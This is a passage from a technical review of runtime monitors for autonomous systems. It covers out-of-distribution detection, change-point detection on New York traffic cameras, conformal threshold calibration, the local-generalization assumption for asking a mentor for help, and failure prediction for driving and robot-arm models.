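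*An Online Statistical Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ma, Zou and Liu, 2025) proposes a rule for operators who care about the share of alarms that are false. Unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the rule controls this share as data arrive. It makes no assumptions about how the p-values depend on one another.

### Change points at New York intersections

Bayesian change-point detection keeps a probability for every possible run length, which is the number of frames since the last change. Let H, the hazard, be the probability of a change at any given frame. After a score s_t, the monitor updates the probabilities by

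P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(run was r) · (1 − H) · p(s_t | r + 1),

P(run restarts at 0) ∝ H · p(s_t | 0),

and rescales them to add up to 1. In the simplest case, the monitor knows the normal and novel score distributions and has to decide only whether the switch has happened. If H = 0.001 and each new score is ten times more probable under the novel distribution, the probability of a change is about 1% after one frame, 10% after two and 53% after three.

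Khalili and colleagues replace the constant hazard with a small neural network. Its inputs are the current novelty score, the change since the previous frame, a moving average, and the state of a gate that controls updates to the reference data. They train it on the labelled start and end times of changes. The data are 1,440 hours of traffic-camera video from 30 intersections in New York, of which 701 hours show sustained departures from normal. The 679 events range from about three minutes of partial lens occlusion to more than 12 hours of construction work. Some of the occlusions and camera tilts are artificial.

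Performance can be measured by event instead of by frame. A false alarm is then a continuous alert that overlaps no real event. Fragmentation is the average number of separate alerts per real event, ideally close to one. Delay is the time from the start of an event to the first alert that overlaps it.

| Method | Delay | False alarms per hour | Alerts per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
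| Constant hazard, H = 0.01 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Constant hazard, tuned | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Learned hazard | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The delays can't be reliably converted to seconds. The paper's appendix defines delay as a number of frames, but its tables give neither a unit nor a frame rate. Three frames would last a tenth of a second at 30 frames a second, but three minutes at one frame a minute, which is as long as the shortest events. Readers can use the delays to rank the four methods, but not to judge whether any of them would be fast enough for a vehicle.

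In a separate test, Khalili and colleagues trained the hazard network on 20 intersections and applied it to the other 10. Delay rose from 3.0 to 3.2, false alarms rose from 1.6 to 1.7 an hour, and the average share of each event covered by alerts fell from 89% to 87%. The network therefore seems to have learned how scores behave at a change rather than what particular streets look like. But all 30 cameras are fixed and in one city. The network also trained on labelled changes, which CUSUM doesn't use.

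Even 1.6 false alarms an hour is about 38 a day for each camera. If the rates in the table held for the whole collection, the learned method would raise more false alerts (about 1,180) than true ones (about 880), even though nearly half of the video is abnormal.

### Calibrating on whole runs

An engineer can avoid modelling the dependence between frames by treating each whole run, such as a drive or robot task, as one observation. The highest score in each normal run is one calibration value, and the threshold is a high quantile of those values. Frames within a run can depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. The guarantee limits the share of normal runs with any false alarm, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

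Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, set a threshold for detecting failures in a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. Their score is the uncertainty of a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images and joint positions from recent ones. They smooth the score over 50 time steps, weighting the latest steps most, and compare its maximum over the run with the threshold. With a threshold meant to accept 85% of normal runs, the monitor correctly classified 87.9% of normal runs and 95.1% of failures, averaged over 32 random splits.

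Each threshold came from only seven normal runs. A new normal run has a one-in-eight chance of scoring higher than all seven, so 12.5% is the lowest false-alarm rate that seven runs can guarantee. Accuracy on normal runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the splits. Ward and colleagues attribute the mismatch with the 85% target to the small sample. They also warn that hardware wear, sensor drift or a different operator can break exchangeability between runs, and that a harmless change such as a new background colour may cause false alarms.

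Limiting false alarms to 1% of a car's drives requires at least 99 calibration drives. If each lasts an hour, they contain 10.7 million frames but count as only 99 observations. A longer drive has more chances to reach a high maximum score, so a threshold calibrated on short trips around town is likely to trigger too many alarms on long journeys.

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* calibrates on whole runs to limit missed detections. For each calibration run, it records the largest embedding distance between a reference image and any frame that truly shows a target situation. With 40 runs and a 10% error level, the threshold is the 37th smallest of these distances. In at least 90% of new runs from the same source, the monitor should recognise every frame that shows the situation.

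In a simulated navigation task, this raised the share of target frames detected to 93%, from 83% with a threshold chosen to balance both kinds of error. The share of detections that were correct fell from 87% to 79%. According to the paper, performance depends on whether the encoder separates the relevant situations. In one of five real robot recordings, the monitor got the order of the task's phases wrong because the embeddings of different phases overlapped.

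### Winter and a dirty lens

Normal inputs change over weeks. A monitor whose reference contains only summer drives will flag every winter day, with its low sun, bare trees and snow. None of the sequential rules solves this, because winter causes a real and lasting change in the scores. If the monitor keeps adding recent frames to its reference, it will come to treat winter as normal, but it can also come to treat a fault as normal.

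Suppose the reference is a moving average with a memory of one day, and dirt building up on the lens shifts a feature by one standard deviation a day for ten days. The average follows about a day behind, so the feature never differs from it by more than one standard deviation. With a memory of a week, the difference reaches about 5.3 standard deviations, while a seasonal change of the same total size spread over 100 days stays below 0.7. The engineer can therefore distinguish the fault from the seasonal change by choosing how fast the reference adapts, but only if the fault develops faster. A lens that yellows over several months would go undetected with either setting.

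Han and colleagues saw this kind of absorption in their forecasting system. A model that kept adapting absorbed a sustained change within 96 steps, while the errors of an unadapted copy stayed at 14 to 17 times their usual level through step 2,000. A detector that monitored the unadapted copy's errors raised an alarm within 960 steps of the change in 28 of 45 runs, and raised none in the 45 matching runs without a change. When it monitored the adapting model's errors instead, it raised no alarms in that window in any of the 45 runs with a change.

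Khalili and colleagues restrict updates to the reference during suspected novel periods. This protects the reference from a sudden fault, but dirt that builds up slowly may never trigger the restriction and so enter the reference day by day. The restriction can also exclude the first snowfall, so that the monitor keeps flagging snow all winter. An engineer can keep a frozen reference beside the updated one and have a person inspect the camera when the two give different scores for a long time. Snow frames belong in the reference if the car is meant to drive in snow, but if the cause is dirt, someone should clean the lens and leave the reference as it was.

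## Does distance from the training data predict failure?

Adding snowy frames to a monitor's reference stops the alarms, but it doesn't make the car drive better in snow. A novelty alarm improves safety only if the car is more likely to go wrong on frames far from its training data than on frames close to it. Dario and colleagues give the usual rationale that neural networks tend to do well on data from the training source and worse on other data. That claim is about averages over whole data sets, whereas a threshold on distance requires the stronger assumption that a single frame's distance predicts the risk on that frame.

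Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, state such an assumption exactly. An agent receives a series of inputs, such as camera frames. For each one it either acts or asks a mentor, for instance a human driver, who demonstrates what to do. Let π(x) be the mentor's action at input x, and let μ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe after taking action y at x. The assumption, called local generalization, is that for every pair of inputs

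| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · |x − x′|,

where L is a constant. In words, an agent that faces x and copies what the mentor did at x′ loses at most L times the distance between them. If L is 0.01 and the inputs are 0.1 apart, copying costs at most one chance in a thousand.

### What asking for help can guarantee

Local generalization isn't enough to keep an agent safe. Suppose each input is a random number between 0 and 1, there are two possible actions, and L = 1. Suppose also that the range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one action has no risk, and the other has a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that knows the safe action in one section can't infer the safe action in the next.

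An agent that meets a million inputs but asks only 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent's rate of questions falls to zero over time, catastrophe becomes almost certain in some situations.

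They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor's answers, and picks a policy at random according to the weights. Before acting, it measures the distance from the new input to the nearest one on which the mentor took the same action, and asks the mentor if that distance exceeds a limit. Learning makes wrong actions rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each. As the number of inputs T grows, the agent's total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of inputs on which it asks approaches zero.

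An ordinary nearest-neighbour monitor compares a frame with every stored input, but this check compares it only with those where the mentor took the proposed action. The agent can therefore ask the mentor about a familiar frame if the mentor never took that action on similar inputs.

The guarantee weakens quickly as features are added. With n features and T inputs, the bound on the extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes 32 times as many inputs with two features and more than 10^308 times as many with 512. This is a worst-case bound, and the extra risk may be much lower on real data, but the bound offers no practical assurance for a typical embedding.

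Plaut and colleagues point out that local generalization only has to hold in some embedding, and that the agent doesn't need to be given that embedding. Their algorithm uses the embedding only for the nearest-neighbour distance, and they suggest that an OOD detector's score could serve as that distance. The engineer still has to supply distances from an embedding in which local generalization holds.

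### A red light and a green one

Raw pixels are a poor choice of features. Suppose a stored frame shows a green traffic light 20 metres ahead, where the mentor drove on, and a new frame shows the same junction with the light at red. In a 640 by 480 image, each lamp covers about 20 pixels. If the change alters 40 pixels by 150 grey levels each, the two frames are about 950 apart. That distance is smaller than the one between the empty road and the road with the child (1,265), and much smaller than the one between the empty road and its shifted copy (7,000).

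If driving on at red causes a crash one time in ten, L must be at least 0.1/950, or about 0.0001. Even with L this small, the assumption allows a large loss between two photographs of the same green light. With sensor noise of 5 grey levels, they are about 3,900 apart, which allows a loss of up to 0.41. Limiting the extra risk to one in a million would require a threshold of about 0.01, but any two different digital frames are at least 1 apart. The monitor would therefore call for help on every frame that wasn't an exact copy of a stored one.

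Suppose an encoder places the red and green lights 10 units apart and repeated views of the same light within 0.01 of each other. For this pair L needs to be only 0.01, and a threshold of 0.01 accepts the repeated views while limiting the extra risk to 1 in 10,000. Doubling every feature halves L, so L is not meaningful on its own. A distance threshold limits risk only in a space where L multiplied by the distance from an ordinary frame to its nearest stored neighbour is small. That product is 0.41 in the pixel example and 0.0001 in this one.

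L also has to cover every pair of situations, not just those involving traffic lights. If the encoder gives the empty road and the road with the child the same embedding, the distance between them is zero. The harm from copying the wrong action is still greater than zero, so no finite L satisfies the assumption.

### Harmless novelty and familiar errors

Local generalization describes an agent that copies a competent mentor, but a driving network computes its own answer, so even in a good feature space it can be wrong on a frame it saw in training. Writing about safety cases, Hodge and colleagues likewise note that errors occur inside the region the training data cover, because of the model's structure or how developers trained it.

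Guérin and colleagues measured how many classifier errors a perfect novelty detector would miss. They tested image classifiers in 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar data, and used the true labels to simulate a detector that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median case. It caught a smaller share when the images showed known classes under altered conditions, or when someone had manipulated the images to fool the network.

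The 93% is probably higher than it would be for a car, because it depends on how common unfamiliar images are in the test. Suppose a classifier gets 6.3% of familiar images wrong, as their CIFAR-10 network did, and every image of a new class wrong. With 10,000 images of each kind, the ideal detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. With 10,000 familiar images and only 100 new ones, it catches 100 of 730, or 14%. When new images are rare, most errors can be on familiar images even if few of those are misclassified.

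Novelty can also be harmless. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the strength of gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the network kept the pole upright even though the cart's movements were far less likely under a probability density fitted to the training runs. Stronger gravity tended to make the network fail, but changing the pole's mass made little difference on average.

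Larger systems behave similarly. *VLA-Scope* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. The model ran 1,400 times in simulation, each time with something changed, such as the lighting, the wording of the instruction or the camera position. It succeeded in 751 of those runs, so a monitor that stopped every altered run would have stopped more successful runs than failed ones.

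Recognising the type of change isn't enough to predict failure either, because runs with the same type of change can end differently. Some changes are also harder to detect than others. A classifier that Zhu and colleagues trained to recognise altered inputs flagged all of the camera changes but only 61% of the changes to object layout, its lowest rate.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should grade monitors by the errors they catch. The choice of measure affects which monitor looks best. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features fall inside boxes drawn around the training features, caught the largest share of errors but didn't stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. They also found that leaving misclassified training images out when fitting the boxes raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 68%.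 For a monitor with a store of frames, the equivalent is to remove the frames that the driving system handles badly, so that similar frames no longer count as familiar.

### Indian streets ranked by familiarity

The best direct evidence for a link between distance and failure on real roads comes from Keser and colleagues' comparison of 19 encoders. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, whose street scenes are mostly German, and ran them on images from India. They scored each Indian image by its likelihood under a normalizing flow fitted to Grounding DINO embeddings of the Cityscapes training images, then kept only the images with the highest likelihood. The table gives the mean intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the true labels agree divided by the area that either covers, calculated for each class, such as road or car, and averaged over classes.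 A perfect score is 100.

| Images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

All three networks did better on the more familiar images, although the score used neither their features nor any labels from India. A score unrelated to errors would have left these figures roughly unchanged. Distance in a suitable space therefore carries some information about error, and that information isn't specific to one network.

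The gain is modest given how many images must be rejected. Rejecting the least familiar three quarters of the images raised the ResNet-50 figure by 5.8 points. Rejecting only the least familiar quarter, where a monitor would start, raised it by 1.15. If the measure were a simple average over images, which it only approximates, the four quarters from most to least familiar would score about 49, 44, 40 and 40, with almost no difference between the two least familiar quarters.

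The experiment also can't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. Indian streets that resemble German ones may have less traffic and clearer lane markings, so any network might make fewer errors on them. Some classes may also be absent from the familiar quarter, which would change an average over classes. A stronger test would compare the score with a simple measure of clutter for each image.

In a car, the monitor would usually apply a fixed threshold instead of ranking the images. In the main benchmark, the same encoder and flow had an FPR95 of 0 on the Indian images, so at that threshold the monitor would have rejected essentially all of them, including the familiar quarter, even though the ranking was informative.

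### Predicting the failure itself

A monitor can try to predict failures without checking whether the input is novel. Lin and colleagues do this for collisions. A network takes a car's position, speed and heading over the last five time steps and predicts them for the next five. The monitor subtracts a required safety margin from the smallest predicted distance between the car and any obstacle, and raises an alarm if the result is less than an allowance for prediction error.

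The allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, which drops the assumption of exchangeability. At each step it is the 1 − δ_t quantile of past prediction errors, and the monitor updates δ_t by

δ_{t+1} = δ_t + γ(δ − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. With their settings, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, an error that exceeds the allowance lowers δ_t by 0.0045, which widens the allowance, and any other error raises δ_t by 0.0005. The two balance when one error in ten is too large. Over a long run the allowance therefore covers about 90% of errors however the data change, though the exceptions can cluster in difficult places.

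In a simulated corridor with five of the car's 21 lidar rays missing, the predictor alone caught 48% of the coming violations of the safety margin. Adding the allowance raised this to 56%. Training the predictor further on cases where it had made large errors raised it to 94%, usually with nearly the full five steps of warning. However, 76% of alarms were then correct, down from 100% for the predictor alone. The added training cases also came from the same kind of sensor fault, so the fault was no longer new to the monitor.

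This monitor still uses an embedding and a distance, but the embedding is the car's physical state and the distance is in metres. If the car moves 10 centimetres, its clearance changes by at most 10 centimetres, so geometry supplies the constant that local generalization leaves unspecified. Lin and colleagues make the strong assumption that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the car's state and the obstacles. If the perception system misses the child, the monitor cannot measure the car's clearance from the child.

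Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, try to catch that kind of miss. They ran YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on labelled photographs and marked each one unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. They then trained two encoders, one to compress the detector's internal features to 64 numbers and the other to do the same for a DINO embedding of the photograph. The score is the angle between the two 64-number outputs, and training makes it small for safe photographs and large for unsafe ones.

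The monitor accepts a photograph only if the cosine similarity between the two encoders' outputs is above 0.843. Two random directions in 64 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.125, so the monitor would almost certainly reject an unfamiliar photograph if the encoders' outputs for it were unrelated.

On 2,693 new photographs from the familiar source, the monitor separated safe photographs from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.93. The AUROC was 0.54 for nearest-neighbour distance on the detector's features and 0.53 for two other novelty scores. With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all photographs. Some of this gain may come from rejecting crowds. If the detector misses each person one time in ten, a photograph of one person has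 a 10% chance of being unsafe and a photograph of 20 people has an 88% chance.

Labels account for part of the monitor's advantage, since the novelty scores were fitted only to safe photographs. But a classifier trained with the same labels on DINO embeddings alone reached 69.1%, so the monitor also needed information from inside the detector.

The gap narrowed on six unfamiliar collections, including cartoons, sketches and photographs taken in bad weather. The new method's average AUROC fell to 0.80, while that of nearest-neighbour distance rose to 0.69. On sketches, nearest-neighbour distance was better than the new method at choosing which images to accept. Distance predicts failure better when some inputs are unfamiliar, which is the case it was meant for. Neither method made the detector safe on these collections. In the images that the new monitor accepted, the detector found only 34.2%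 of the people on average, compared with 29.1% with no monitor.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to detect robot-arm failures, using only whether each run succeeded or failed as labels. The network takes the embeddings that a vision-language-action model produces as it acts, and outputs a failure score at each step. Training requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one, rather than labeling every step of a failed run as a failure, because most of those steps are normal. It also encourages scores within a failed run to stay higher after their sharpest rise than before it. The threshold for flagging a failure is calibrated on successful runs.

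The table gives the balanced accuracy on tasks the detector was not trained on. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag, so guessing scores 0.5. LIBERO-10 and VLABench are simulated benchmarks, and π₀ and π₀.₅ are two more vision-language-action models.

| Model and tasks | Mahalanobis | Cosine nearest neighbour | Trained on outcomes |
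|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| π₀, LIBERO-10 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| π₀.₅, VLABench | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, cubes | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| π₀.₅, real arm, kitchen | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Park and colleagues also gave the distance scores embeddings from failed runs, so the trained detector's access to examples of failure doesn't fully explain the difference. On VLABench, though, nearest-neighbour distance did almost as well as the trained detector. The distance scores' performance also depended more on whether the task had been seen before. With OpenVLA, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.67 on familiar tasks and 0.51 on new ones, which is no better than guessing.

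The trained detector has no fixed distance function, but it still can't distinguish two runs that produce the same embeddings. The labels add evidence about which differences matter, but only for the kinds of failure in the recordings. For example, a car's developers can stage many missed cones in a car park but can't record many collisions with children.

Examples of failure are scarce, but a monitor can do without them by checking for what a correct answer requires. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes rejecting an image if the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its landing estimate has been shown to rely. Those features can be missing even when the image looks ordinary and the estimate is confident. The check detects only missing features, so it might not catch a van parked on the runway if every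 required feature is still present.

Zhu and colleagues combine both approaches. Their first stage uses the opening image and instruction to detect whether something has changed, and what. If so, a second stage estimates the risk of failure from the type of change, the arm's movements so far and an average of the model's internal features. Tested on all 1,400 altered runs, the second stage had an AUROC of 0.85 after 60 actions, and 0.79 without the internal features. In the full design, however, a run that the first stage classifies as familiar gets no risk estimate. That would include the 39% of layout changes that the first stage missed, and the roughly 94% of unaltered scenes that it correctly recognised, even if the arm later failed there.
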